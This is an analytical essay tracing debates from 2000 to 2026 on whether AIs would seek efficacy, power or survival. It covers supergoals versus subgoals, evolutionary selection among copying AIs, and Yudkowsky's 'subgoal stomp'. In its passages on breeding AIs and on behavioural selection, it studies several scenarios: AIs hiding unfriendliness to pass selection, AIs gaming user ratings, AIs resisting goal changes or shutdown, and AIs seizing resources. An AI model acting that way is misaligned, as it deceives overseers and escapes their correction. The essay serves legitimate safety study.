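Yudkowsky usually tested a proposed goal by asking how it had got into the AI. On 7 September Jon Reeves suggested that an AI, like most intelligent beings, would value diversity. Yudkowsky asked why "an arbitrary piece of source code" would start to value it. Friendliness, he said, would be there because the programmers had put it there.

An AI could come to seek efficacy without anyone giving it that goal. On 30 September Yudkowsky wrote that curiosity is a reasonable subgoal of friendliness and doesn't need "independent motive force". When O'Regan asked how that could be, Yudkowsky replied that a mind needs curiosity to think, learn and discover. It needs to do those things to become better at "manipulating reality" in general, and a mind that is better at manipulating reality can be friendly more efficiently. This also answers O'Regan's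 earlier claim that a superintelligence must have a basic drive for enlightenment, since it could want enlightenment for the sake of being friendly.

The third link in the chain is efficacy. Yudkowsky didn't think an AI needed a separate part to pursue it, because he thought subgoals exist only "as regularities in plans". If an AI draws up a thousand plans for helping people, and nine hundred of them begin with learning chemistry, then learning chemistry is a subgoal. Nobody has to write it into the code, and the AI doesn't have to value chemistry, which it will skip in the other hundred plans.

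Eugene Leitl, who argued elsewhere in the thread that evolution would persist among AIs, objected to almost all of this. He replied that being better at manipulating reality also serves the exact opposite of friendliness, since "a totally impotent devil is not much of a devil". Two days before the chain, Fabulich had quoted a similar concession from Yudkowsky, who wrote that the best strategy in chess isn't obviously affected by whether the player's supergoal is friendliness or hostility.

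Leitl meant this as an objection, and it would be a good one against someone who took an AI's curiosity or growing competence as a sign of friendliness. But Yudkowsky had claimed only that a friendly AI would want to be competent. Together, the two remarks come close to instrumental convergence, because they make efficacy a subgoal of both friendliness and its opposite. They fall short because instrumental convergence covers a wide range of goals, and neither man tried to say how many others efficacy would serve.

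Leitl also complained that "friendly" means different things to different people, and suggested "Eliezer-Friendly" as a more honest name. The day before the chain, Yudkowsky had quoted a standard from a work in progress. He would count an AI as at least a partial success if it didn't destroy or modify any sentient being without permission, and if it tried to fulfil legitimate requests after checking for unintended consequences. This is clearer than "friendly", though people could still disagree about which requests are legitimate.

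Another poster, whose name is missing from the archived copy, argued on 1 October that it makes no difference whether an AI has subgoals. People use subgoals, the poster said, because they aren't clever enough to work directly from what they ultimately want. They walk to the front door to get to the car, which they drive to work to earn money. The poster wrote that the important thing is an AI's ability to rank any two states of the world by its top-level goal. Ideally, the AI would behave as if it had considered every possible action and picked the best.

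If this is right, leaving efficacy out of an AI's list of goals won't stop it from seeking efficacy. An AI without any subgoals would still collect processors whenever the best plan included collecting them, and would stop when it no longer did. But a real machine can't consider every action, so it may keep following a rule of thumb that no longer helps.

The poster thought there could be only one top-level goal, since several might contradict one another, but that it could have parts, such as "maximise A as long as B doesn't fall below a certain minimum". Designers could use B to build a limit into the goal, as with the theorem prover's hundred hours. If B is the amount of computing power left for everyone else, an AI that seized every computer would fail to meet its own goal. But this works only if the designers think of B beforehand and B measures what they care about.

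Atkins doubted that friendliness could be a top-level goal, because in most living things it serves survival, and a creature that put friendliness first would usually get killed. She added that nobody designs living things around a top-level goal, and that nobody yet knew whether such a design would be stable. But den Otter's point about survival also applies to a friendly AI, so the AI might die for its friends but wouldn't ignore danger.

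### Is the distinction sound?

Yudkowsky's case against Thompson depends on the difference between supergoals and subgoals, and in June 2001 Finney questioned whether that difference was well defined. Yudkowsky had defined supergoals as what a mind views as inherently desirable. Finney pointed out that plants and bacteria seem to have goals without viewing anything as desirable, and that people are often wrong about their own motives. For example, someone may sincerely value a thing for itself when the real purpose is to attract a partner.

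Yudkowsky replied that a thermostat shows goal-oriented behaviour but has no model of the world, so it has neither supergoals nor subgoals. In people, he said, a goal that helps attract a partner is a subgoal if the wish to attract one is represented somewhere in the mind, even unconsciously. It is a supergoal if attracting a partner only explains why evolution favoured the behaviour. He gave condoms as evidence that people's goals can differ from the evolutionary reasons for them, since people who use condoms want sex but not reproduction.

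This makes the distinction clear in principle, but applying it requires knowing what is represented in a mind, which often nobody knows. Finney didn't think the argument about AI required that knowledge. He wrote that even if a supergoal is only whatever justifies a subgoal, it is still valid to criticise an argument in which the subgoal inherently overrides the supergoal. This objection is enough to answer Thompson.

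### Testing the definitional reading

On 24 September, Thompson partly accepted supergoals and stated the definitional reading more openly than before. He listed processes he considered "integral to intelligence", including acting to achieve a goal and acting "to maximize my survivability". He thought people should use another word for an AI that lacked them. Whether intelligence requires these processes depends on how the word is defined, and people have since written down many definitions.

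In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their earlier paper, *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006), described what they were trying to capture as a "flexible capacity to succeed". Taken literally, neither phrase makes seeking efficacy part of intelligence, because an agent can leave an ability unused.

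The mathematical version is less clear-cut. It covers every environment that a computer could simulate, with a cap on the total reward an agent can earn in each. An agent's score is the sum over all these environments *μ* of 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*μ*), where *V*(*μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect in *μ* and *K*(*μ*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces *μ*. Simpler environments therefore count for more. Because the score depends on what the agent earns, an agent that could get past an obstacle to a reward but doesn't try gets no credit for the ability.

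A made-up case with three environments shows how this affects Thompson's question. The first has no removable limit. In the second, removing a limit raises the reward from 0.4 to 1. In the third, removing a limit wastes time and lowers the reward from 1 to 0.6. Their shortest programs are one, two and three bits long, so their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8.

| What the agent does about limits | Reward in the first | Reward in the second | Reward in the third | Score | Score if the second and third swap weights |
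| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaves them all alone | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.725 | 0.800 |
| Removes them all | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.825 | 0.775 |
| Removes them only when it pays | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.875 |

An agent can't get the top score if it leaves in place obstacles whose removal would increase its reward, which partly supports Thompson's view. But it can't get the top score by removing every limit either. An agent that got round its goal to pursue something else would earn less, because the environment sets the reward. Seeking efficacy therefore raises the score only when it increases reward, as on the instrumental reading. Because the measure covers so many environments, a high-scoring agent must be ready to remove limits in some of them, but it may have a job in which doing so never helps.

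The weights are open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects Legg and Hutter's reason for giving simple environments more weight, which is Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. In the table, swapping two weights reverses the order of the two cruder agents, though the third still scores highest. The measure is also purely theoretical. The highest-scoring agent is AIXI, Hutter's mathematical ideal, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) notes that the measure isn't suitable for evaluating real agents directly.

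Some other definitions are closer to Thompson's view. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), in which Legg and Hutter gathered about seventy, includes the AI researcher Roger Schank's "Intelligence means getting better over time". Anything that gets better at achieving its goals gains efficacy, though it may do so because someone else is training it. A longer entry requires a system that "can improve its own cognitive ability", which is again a capacity. Pei Wang's definition, which *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) quotes in a later form, is further from Thompson's view. It describes intelligence as the capacity to adapt "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". By that standard, a machine that does excellent work within a tight limit shows intelligence whether or not it tries to loosen the limit.

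### Intelligence and power

Another problem with defining intelligence as goal achievement is that the definition also fits power. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes running into this problem in *the mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026). In a conversation, he had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel concluded that he had "basically defined intelligence as power", and that by this definition nobody had ever been more intelligent than Stalin.

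Legg and Hutter's definition doesn't have this result, because it measures every agent across the same environments. Stalin achieved what he did as the head of one state. Scoring him by their definition would also require testing him in settings such as a chess tournament, a chemistry laboratory and a village where nobody had heard of him. Patel's objection applies to people who judge a mind's ability by how much it has achieved in a single life.

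He claims that power comes mostly from authority and trust, which get large numbers of people to work with you. He thinks that games like Go and Diplomacy, which reward clever strategy, have misled people about this. Physicists don't run the world, and training an AI to be very good at coding doesn't give it authority. Thompson had made a similar point in September 2000, when he wrote that someone can know the exact odds at roulette and still be unable to turn that knowledge into power.

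This weakens the link between being intelligent and having power, but the necessity claim is about seeking power. Patel doesn't deny that an AI could seek it. A very capable system with little authority may have more to gain from authority than one that already has plenty. If power rests on trust, the system might seek it by being useful. In the original thread, Lorrey had predicted that a superintelligence would solve people's problems to earn more processing power and autonomy.

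Patel also contrasts individuals with groups. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, while Britain, which had many people like him, built an empire. Some of Patel's readers replied that an AI is more like Britain, since it can run as thousands of copies that share what they know. This is a good reply, and Patel partly agrees with it, since he expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else. By November, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel expected superintelligence by 2030, but he still described GPT-6 as a narrow intelligence that can solve Millennium Prize problems in mathematics but can't edit his videos.

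### Can people impose friendliness on a superior?

Zero Powers never accepted that an AI would keep a final goal. On the first day of the thread, Zero Powers asked whether a sentient AI would start to wonder why it was here and what was in its own interest, adding "Won't it read Rand?", a reference to the novelist Ayn Rand, who defended selfishness. A poster signing as xgl answered that self-interest is an evolved adaptation and that for a superintelligence "all that matters is the goal".

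Yudkowsky added that an AI should keep its initial goals until it had something better, even if they lacked an ultimate justification. But if there was an objective morality, he said, those goals would "get junked anyway". Zero Powers took this as almost conceding that there was little assurance of a friendly AI. Yudkowsky did concede this for the case where there is an objective morality, because people would then be safe only if that morality happened to favour them.

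Zero Powers expected the AI to ask what was best for it, "considering the kind of being I am". He did not expect it to answer that it should obey ignorant humans. But Finney had pointed out that choosing requires some standard, so the AI would need one to judge what is best. If it is the kind of being whose final goal is friendliness, it may well answer that it should stay friendly.

The argument came back in February 2002, when Yudkowsky complained that people still ignored the distinction between supergoals and subgoals. John K Clark had written that the goal hierarchy wouldn't matter unless the AI felt its existence to be "intrinsically" more desirable than oblivion, and Yudkowsky asked why Clark had included that word. An AI that valued its existence only as a means would still have a reason to protect it.

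Zero Powers now argued that "friendliness cannot be imposed on one's superior", and used human genes as the example. Greater intelligence at first helped the genes spread. Then people became intelligent enough to keep enjoying sex, which Zero Powers called a subgoal that the genes had imposed, while skipping the supergoal, children. By this argument, an AI that was curious, generally intelligent and self-aware would treat its makers' goals the same way.

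In his reply Yudkowsky described sex as a supergoal of the human mind and a subgoal only of evolution. On that description, people who use contraception are pursuing something they want for its own sake, not escaping their own final goal. Evolution selected minds by their number of descendants but produced minds that wanted something else. The difference hardly showed until people were clever enough to invent reliable contraception. Programmers could fail in the same way, by building an AI that never had friendliness as a goal rather than one that throws it off. If they reward an AI for satisfied users, they may get one that wants high ratings, and nobody may notice until it is able to get the ratings without satisfying anyone.

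Yudkowsky drew a different lesson. He thought evolution had lost control partly because it "instructed" people to do things without telling them why. People had also evolved ways of arguing about morality and choosing new moralities, and these had grown stronger as knowledge built up. He wasn't worried that an ordinary AI would throw off its goals, because an AI judges any change to its goals by the goals it has now. He feared that this would make its goals "automatically, eternally, and absolutely stable" even where the programmers had made a mistake. He therefore wanted the AI to treat its current goals as an approximation of what the programmers had meant to specify, and to correct them as it learned more.

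That would let the programmers fix an error, but it gives up some of the stability he had relied on in his argument against Thompson. An AI that can question its supergoals could wrongly conclude that they are mistaken. How well it corrects them depends on what it thinks they approximate, and the programmers have to get that right as well.

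## The evolutionary argument, from 2000 to 2026

Yudkowsky's answer to Thompson concerned what a single mind wants. Leitl thought this left out what happens once many AIs are copying themselves. In the same thread, he argued that such AIs would come to compete with one another whatever their designers had wanted, which is an early version of the selection reading.

### Leitl and Yudkowsky

On 29 September 2000 Leitl wrote that Darwinian evolution requires only "imperfect replication in face of limited resources". He thought imperfect copying and limited resources might themselves follow from replication, given the constraints of the physical world. In his view, this applied equally to bacteria and programs.

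The evolutionary argument applies to AI in the same way as it did to the theorem provers that took up idle machine time. Copying errors create variation, and when there isn't room for every copy, the versions better at acquiring processors crowd out the rest.

Two days earlier, Leitl had predicted that one AI would improve itself so quickly that it wiped out its rivals. "Only then it radiates," he wrote, meaning that it would split into many kinds, as a few finches that reach empty islands can give rise to a dozen species. Yudkowsky asked which supergoal would make this a good subgoal. He argued that splitting wouldn't help an AI to be friendly, survive or be happy, or to maximise anything inside or outside itself. He concluded that a superintelligence would do it only if it had an explicit drive to reproduce and diversify "at the expense of its own welfare".

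Leitl answered on 2 October that diversification is "one of these emergent properties", so no goal is required. Yudkowsky was asking what reason an AI could have for diversifying, whereas Leitl was describing what happens to a population of AIs. Latin similarly developed into French and Italian over several centuries, though its speakers were trying to make their neighbours understand them, not to create new languages.

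They did disagree about whether there would be a population. An AI that foresaw the results of imperfect copying, and disliked them, could refuse to copy itself or could check every copy. Leitl had considered this. He wrote that an AI that stays in one place can control only what is within its reach, and that to control more it has to send out a clone, which makes a population of two. It could make the clones brittle, so that altered ones break, but he thought this needed "lots of complex assumptions". He also denied that any design could be unbeatable, because how well a design does depends on what else is in the population. Yudkowsky's question about goals is still relevant, since an AI's goals may determine whether it starts copying itself, as Leitl's argument requires.

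### How a small advantage takes over

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks takes three conditions for selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin: variation, inheritance and unequal spread. Imperfect copying provides the first two but not the third. For example, an error that changes a comment in a program's code does not affect how often people copy the program.

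Leitl's conclusion also needs a fourth condition, that nobody has lasting control over which AIs multiply. Dogs meet the first three, but breeders choose which dogs reproduce, so selection produces breeds such as poodles, with the traits breeders want.

Suppose there is room for a million AIs, and one in every thousand has a habit that lets it make 5% more copies per generation than the others. Whenever there are more than a million, AIs are deleted at random until a million remain. After *n* generations, the ratio of fast copiers to ordinary AIs is 1.05^*n* / 999.

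| Generation | Fast copiers | Ordinary AIs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| 50 | 11,000 | 989,000 |
| 100 | 116,000 | 884,000 |
| 150 | 602,000 | 398,000 |
| 200 | 945,000 | 55,000 |
| 250 | 995,000 | 5,000 |

After fifty generations the population is still 99% ordinary, and an observer might conclude that nothing is happening. The fast copiers become a majority at generation 142. Hendrycks points out that the number of generations matters, not the time they take. For people, 250 generations take more than 6,000 years, but for programs that copy themselves once an hour they take about ten days.

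The outcome also depends on how many AIs have the habit at the start. If only one in the million had it, the fast copiers would need 284 generations to reach a majority, and an accident might well destroy the first one before it spread. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) proves that Darwinian adaptation can take arbitrarily long when the best-adapted type starts out rare. In its model, AIs that direct their own redesign adapt faster than selection alone would allow, provided they learn well enough. In that case, their goals matter again, as Yudkowsky had assumed.

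The ordinary AIs in the table nearly die out because the room is fixed. If it kept growing, their numbers could grow too, even while their share fell as it does here. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, distinguishes these two senses of being outcompeted. He would count even a falling share alone as a disaster if the types in relative decline were the only ones with lives worth living, because the winners would use up resources that the others could have put to better use.

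### Breeding friendly AIs

On the first day of the thread, J. R. Molloy had proposed using selection to make AIs friendly. Molloy wrote that anyone who can build one AI can copy it millions of times, so developers should let the AIs compete for the right to reproduce and terminate all but the friendliest. After many generations, docility would be part of the AIs' "genetic code", and by the time they surpassed human intelligence, they would be more trustworthy than any human.

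In the example above, a breeder doesn't have to be very thorough. Suppose the fast copiers are the unfriendly AIs, and the breeder finds and deletes one in ten of them each generation. Their growth relative to the others falls from 1.05 to 1.05 × 0.9 = 0.945, and they die out. But suppose one AI in a thousand is a fast copier that hides its unfriendliness, and the breeder catches only one in a hundred of these each generation. Their relative growth is 1.05 × 0.99 = 1.0395, so by generation 179 most of the breeder's AIs are unfriendly but very good at seeming friendly.

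Leitl replied the next morning by asking how Molloy meant to supervise a billion AIs and guarantee that they would not be hostile "in all possible situations". He also asked whether a dog had ever bitten Molloy. He thought advanced AIs would be useful because people couldn't predict what they would do, and impossible to contain for the same reason.

Leitl accepted that cooperation can evolve among agents that meet repeatedly, recognise each other and gain from their dealings. But he thought a superintelligence would gain as little from people as people gain from an ant colony three streets away. This doesn't quite answer Molloy, because under the proposal people decide which AIs reproduce, so an AI has much to gain by pleasing them. It would have much less to gain once it could copy itself without permission. On 28 September Leitl said that he knew of no method for keeping AIs friendly. He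 thought the only thing that might work was to build no AIs by evolutionary methods until people could upload their minds.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models a similar arrangement, in which people can restore AIs that fail and give extra resources to those whose behaviour they prefer. Natural selection can then favour a mixture of behaviour that benefits people and behaviour that benefits the AIs. But if people target their help too inaccurately, selection favours no alignment, even when the AIs cannot restore themselves. The AIs' dependence on people therefore leads to alignment only if people can tell which AIs deserve their help.

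### Who controls the copying?

Bostrom asked what it would take to control evolution among advanced minds, including uploads. He imagined some minds that spend part of their time on love, humour and art, and others that only work and multiply. If the second kind spread faster, they would eventually dominate, even if they started as a small minority. He saw no strong reason for or against expecting this.

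One remedy is to stop the second kind from arising. Bostrom agreed that error-correcting codes could make copying almost perfect, which would remove the random errors that Leitl's argument starts from. But minds also change by learning, growing and exchanging parts, and he thought that only a completely static society could prevent every dangerous change. The other remedy is to change which kind of mind has the advantage, for instance by taxing the minds that only work and subsidising the rest. A single region that did this would fall behind regions that didn't. Bostrom concluded that only a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making power at the top, could control evolution. Yudkowsky's Sysop would have been a singleton.

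Hendrycks argues that companies and armies already face the problem of Bostrom's region. If one firm tells its AI never to break the law and another tells its AI not to get caught, the second AI has more options, so it will tend to do better and other firms will copy it. Developers choose which AIs to build, but competition limits their choices so much that Hendrycks sees little use in distinguishing artificial from natural selection. He expects this to produce "selfish" AIs, which spread their own information at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to.

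Hendrycks uses "selfish" very broadly. He says that an AI that automates a task and leaves someone jobless has often behaved selfishly, which would make a pocket calculator selfish too if it put someone out of work. Being selfish in this sense doesn't imply seeking power. Hendrycks accepts this, and points out that an agent that hoards power may leave fewer successors than one that gives some of it up to create allies. He contrasts this "fitness convergence" with instrumental convergence. Still, he expects power-seeking and self-preservation to help many AIs spread. For example, a firm is more likely to switch off an AI that is easy to switch off than one that has become part of its daily work.

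The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that meeting Lewontin's conditions isn't enough to make AIs selfish. They argue that selection becomes less Darwinian as intelligent, far-sighted agents take more control of it, and that AI development resembles the domestication of animals. Boudry does take the danger of undirected selection seriously. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), he calls natural selection a proven way of producing selfish creatures and considers instrumental convergence more doubtful.

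Two biologists and an AI researcher objected that AI development has no central breeder, since anyone can copy and modify an openly released model. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that dogs never had a central breeder either, and that breeders with different tastes make it less likely that every AI turns out the same. The three critics also pointed out that farmers don't breed cattle for intelligence, whereas people do breed AIs for it and so close the intelligence gap that lets them stay in control. Boudry answers that chess programs are now far better than grandmasters and are no harder to control than before. But a chess program only chooses chess moves, so its strength gives it no way to interfere with its operators.

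The critics' other argument is close to Leitl's question to Molloy. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that breeders can judge a complex AI only by its behaviour, and that behavioural tests are likely to miss rare catastrophic failures. Both sides agree that AIs evolving outside human control would be dangerous, and that attempts to eradicate them would favour whichever were hardest to eradicate. Boudry thinks this will plausibly happen at some point, but expects a long arms race like the one against computer viruses rather than the end of humanity.

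Human control over copying may also weaken gradually. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) predicts that people will keep control at first by deciding which AIs get computing power, even as AIs design more of their successors. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) therefore want a measurable test of when a system has become evolvable enough for regulators to step in.

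### Selection for usefulness

On 21 November 2025 a subscriber forwarded Eric Drexler's essay *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything* (2025) to the successor of the Extropians list. Drexler accepts that selection shapes AI but distinguishes it from natural selection, which acts on whole organisms, so that an organism that dies without reproducing passes nothing on. In machine learning, training changes a model's parameters to reduce its errors on tasks, researchers keep the designs that learn well, and people deploy the systems they find useful. None of these stages targets a system's own survival, so Drexler expects AIs to apply their intelligence when someone gives them a task or a role, without having drives of their own. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly traces the desire to dominate to a history of competing for resources, which AI lacks.

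Drexler gives two more differences from biology. Unsuccessful intermediate versions of a model still contribute information to later ones, and one team can adopt another's invention, whereas bats can never acquire birds' wings. The second difference limits his conclusion a little, because a trait that makes an AI popular could also spread from one company's models to another's.

His claim is about what happens by default, and he allows for exceptions. An AI may pick up self-preserving behaviour from the human writing it learns from, from reinforcement learning, from a design that maintains persistent goals, or from economic pressure on AIs and corporations, which he tells readers to beware. He calls these contingent risks and thinks that better training, design and governance can address them.

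But selection can favour survival without anyone making survival the target. Suppose a company has two assistants that are equally good at their work, but customers grow fond of only one. When the company tries to retire both, customers protest, so it keeps the popular one and bases the next model on it, whether or not that assistant wants to survive. Hendrycks gives the similar example of AIs that imitate dead relatives, whose users would be outraged at a proposal to delete them. This fits Drexler's main worry, that selection will produce systems that are too good at pleasing people.

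Good performance in training doesn't show why an AI performs well, either. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* predicts that AIs will have whatever motivations lead to behaviour that gets those motivations selected. Very different motivations can lead to such behaviour. One model might solve problems because it wants to solve them, and another because it wants its trainers to leave its goals unchanged. If both solve the same problems, selection for performance neither favours the second nor removes it.

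### The 2026 selection-pressure post

Drexler holds that selection gives AIs no drive for power by default. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, posted on the discussion site LessWrong in April 2026, draws on the philosopher Nick Land to argue that selection will make intelligence itself the goal. Its author, who writes as lumpenspace, accepts that a superintelligence could in principle want only paperclips, but claims that goals that "natively route through intelligence" have a Darwinian advantage among agents that improve themselves and compete. A paperclip maximiser has to keep its idea of a paperclip intact while its understanding of physics changes, and to keep translating between the two. A rival that values intelligence for its own sake does not have this extra work.

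The usual reply is that a paperclip maximiser can treat intelligence as a subgoal and postpone making paperclips until it has no rivals. The post accepts this but argues that the agent could still lose over the long run. The outcome depends on whether preserving the paperclip goal slows the agent's growth repeatedly or only once. Suppose the two kinds of agent start out equally common, and preserving the goal slows growth by 1% every generation. After 500 generations, paperclip maximisers make up less than 1% of the population. If they are slowed only once, while they work out that intelligence is useful and remember it, they fall slightly behind at the start and then keep pace. The post offers no measurement that would show which case applies.

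Readers raised several objections. One was that the orthogonality thesis, in both its weak and strong forms, concerns which minds someone could build, and that nobody denies competition makes some goals more likely than others. That is right about the thesis as its defenders state it, but it does not refute the post's claim about competition. In response to the suggestion that a reflective AI would notice its goal was an accident of training, another reader pointed out that people know evolution gave them their love for their children and still love them.

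A third objection was that selection may not favour intelligence. Ants do very well with little of it, and huge numbers of simple agents that copy themselves quickly might outcompete a few clever ones. The author answered that ants aren't competing with people to rule the universe, and that people could change the ants' environment faster than ants could adapt. This answer is less convincing for microbes. As Boudry notes, centuries of effort have eradicated only one human infectious disease, smallpox.

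The author considers the singleton the strongest objection, since an AI with a trivial goal might win early and end competition. He replies that the singleton would still need intelligence to repair itself, watch for threats and police its descendants. But this makes intelligence useful to the singleton without making it the final goal. With no rivals left, nothing would replace an AI that wanted paperclips unless it failed to control its own copies, which Leitl expected and Yudkowsky saw no reason to expect.

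Intelligence is not one of the conditions for selection. A simple computer worm that makes slightly faulty copies of itself could meet all of them, and a superintelligence that nobody copies would not. The selection reading therefore describes a tendency of populations that meet those conditions, not something every intelligent system must do. Even in such a population, AIs come to seek efficacy or power only if doing so gets them copied more often, and sometimes being likeable will get them copied more.

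## 2001 to 2008: can useful subgoals become ends in themselves?

When Yudkowsky told Thompson that he had confused supergoals with subgoals, Yudkowsky assumed that an AI would keep the two apart. But a friendly AI that wanted efficacy as a means to friendliness might come to want it for its own sake. Nine months later, on 15 June 2001, he published *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky 2001), a near-book-length document that dealt with this worry among many others. It described a design for an AI that would benefit people and go on doing so however intelligent it became.

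### Convergent subgoals

In this design a subgoal gets all its value from the goals it leads to. In Yudkowsky's worked example, doing A is worth 23.75 to an AI and not doing it is worth 8.94, so A is better by 14.81. An event E with an 83% chance of leading to A is worth 83% of 14.81, or 12.29. If something that A leads to becomes less desirable and the value of A drops to 19, A's advantage falls to 10.06 and the value of E falls to 8.35. If A became no better than the alternative, the AI would have no reason to bring about E.

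Some subgoals nevertheless turn up under many different supergoals. Yudkowsky called them "convergent" and wrote that they "will pop up even if not designed". He thought the most obvious one was "acquisition of personal effectiveness", which is a form of efficacy-seeking. Strictly, the effectiveness need not be the AI's own. An AI with a typical goal needs the future to contain some effective entity with that goal, and an entity newly arrived from the star Aldebaran would serve as well as the AI itself. Staying alive and becoming more capable are only the simplest ways for the AI to ensure that such an entity exists.

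These subgoals are not useful for every goal. If a goal can be achieved once and never undone, the AI has no reason to continue existing once it has achieved it. If its supergoal is to shut itself down, survival is no use to it. Yudkowsky concluded that convergence is a fact about goal systems in general, which "doesn't lend the subgoal magical powers in any specific goal system".

For example, suppose that more computing power would help achieve 95 of 100 possible goals. Somebody who knows only that an AI has one of these goals, each equally likely, should be 95% confident that more computing power would help it. But if the AI's actual goal is one of the other five, the usefulness of computing power for the 95 gives it no reason to want more. The 95% is still a good reason for people to be careful with an AI whose goal they don't know. Yudkowsky thought one use of the idea was to predict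 what an AI would do if its friendliness failed completely.

He welcomed some convergent subgoals, including self-improvement and, as he had told O'Regan, curiosity. He wanted to avoid two others. One was protecting the AI's current supergoals, which would stop it from correcting its programmers' mistakes. The other was turning human bodies into "computronium", matter rearranged to compute. An AI that could do 99.9% of its job with the computers it already had would still convert the whole solar system for the other 0.1% if nothing in its goals counted against it.

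### Subgoal stomp

Yudkowsky used the term "subgoal stomp" for a subgoal that defeats the goal it was meant to serve. In his main example, somebody asks an AI to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers. The AI turns all the matter in the solar system into computronium to work on the problem, exterminating humanity in the process. If it was working on the problem because a person asked it to, it has killed the person who wanted the answer. Yudkowsky called this a larger version of putting your shoes on before your socks.

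He thought it could happen in two ways, one of which was that the AI might fail to look far enough ahead. As a safeguard, it could estimate how many grams of matter an action would affect and check the consequences more thoroughly when the number was large. He also argued that an AI intelligent enough to convert the solar system would be intelligent enough to notice that doing so wasn't friendly, and that its programmers would first see many smaller mistakes of this kind in the laboratory.

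Alternatively, the programmers might make the proof the AI's supergoal, which Yudkowsky thought would take "sheer gibbering stupidity". In that case the AI isn't confused about its goals. The programmers wanted the proof only as a means, and not enough to kill six billion people for it, but they gave the AI the goal without the reasons behind it. Their subgoal therefore became an end in itself for the AI.

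People seem able to mistake a means for an end within a single mind. Yudkowsky worried about the "flawed idealist" who gathers power for a cause and then sacrifices the cause to keep the power. This is easier with power that works for any purpose, such as Rockefeller's, than with power like Gandhi's, which depended on his cause. Yudkowsky thought the tendency was strictly an evolved bias, and that an AI without it would not be tempted.

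Yudkowsky also discussed habits, since many people thought that an AI which kept pursuing a subgoal might get stuck in it. In his example, a programmer asks an AI the time every evening for eight weeks, always between 6:22 and 6:53. One day the programmer asks at 7:13, and the AI, which has got used to starting its answer with "six", says that it is 6:13. It doesn't value saying "six", so it would count this as a mistake and try to prevent it from happening again. In a footnote, Yudkowsky made an exception for habits that affect how an AI edits its own goals. He called this a "genuine scenario for catastrophic failure", because the AI might then change the standard by which it would have recognised the mistake.

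Other people asked whether an AI might come to find curiosity more interesting than friendliness. Yudkowsky replied that the answer depends on what "interesting" means. If it means that pleasure keeps strengthening the AI's thoughts about curiosity, he argued, this does not make those thoughts more desirable, and the AI chooses by what is desirable. If "interesting" just means "desirable", the objector has to explain where this second standard of desirability came from.

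This is a good answer for the AI he was describing, which has a separate system for evaluating goals. He wrote that positive feedback shouldn't be able to wipe out entire thought systems "(as in a neural network)". Today's leading AIs are neural networks, and developers train them partly by rewarding what works. The rewards may strengthen a useful habit without strengthening any record of what it was useful for. Yudkowsky's argument therefore doesn't rule out curiosity or efficacy becoming a final goal for these systems. Experiments are needed to find out whether either does.

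He also wondered what an AI would do after achieving a goal that nothing could undo. Every possible action would then be worth nothing to it. He thought it would probably stop acting, act at random, or fixate on subgoals it had failed to cancel. If one of those subgoals was to collect computers, the AI would seem to value computers for their own sake.

A person can follow a rule even when it looks pointless without making it a final goal. Yudkowsky mentioned people who always leave for the airport half an hour early. They usually waste the half hour, but they can't foresee every delay, and missing a flight is much worse. Some people may have reason to go further and make themselves unable to break an oath. If knowing that they might break it would halve their resolve, it isn't worth keeping that option for a 1% chance that breaking it will be right. By giving up the option, they would deliberately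 turn a means into something very like an end. Yudkowsky doubted that this reasoning would fully apply to AIs.

### Goertzel and the stability of final goals

Goertzel had called *Creating Friendly AI* "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years", and Yudkowsky quoted this at the front. Within a year, Goertzel was arguing that the design was very unlikely to work. In an essay on the morality of AIs, Goertzel (2002) accepted that values form a hierarchy, with a few basic ones at the top and particular moral rules below. But he thought the lower values also strengthen the higher ones, so a real value system is also a "heterarchy".

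The difference matters if an AI loses its top goal. Suppose it values curiosity because curiosity helps it to be friendly. In Yudkowsky's design, if it stopped valuing friendliness, it would also stop valuing curiosity, unless curiosity served another of its goals. In a heterarchy, curiosity and a love of truth might support each other, and both could remain after the AI stopped valuing friendliness.

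Goertzel objected most to making friendliness the top goal. He thought minds naturally place abstract values above concrete ones, and that "be good to humans" was too concrete and an unnatural top priority for a nonhuman mind. He expected the AI's values to shift towards the more natural order as it rewrote itself, so starting with the wrong order meant "virtually guaranteeing a total upheaval of the value hierarchy". He preferred to build in abstract values, such as creating new patterns and preserving useful old ones, and later teach the AI to value life and happiness. In his own system, Novamente, a component called the PleasureNode rewarded the abstract values directly.

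Goertzel wanted to make something like curiosity a basic value, whereas Yudkowsky wanted it only as a subgoal. Goertzel saw the risk that an AI with this basic value might become superhumanly good at mathematics or at analysing weather data without ever learning to tell whether a human is happy.

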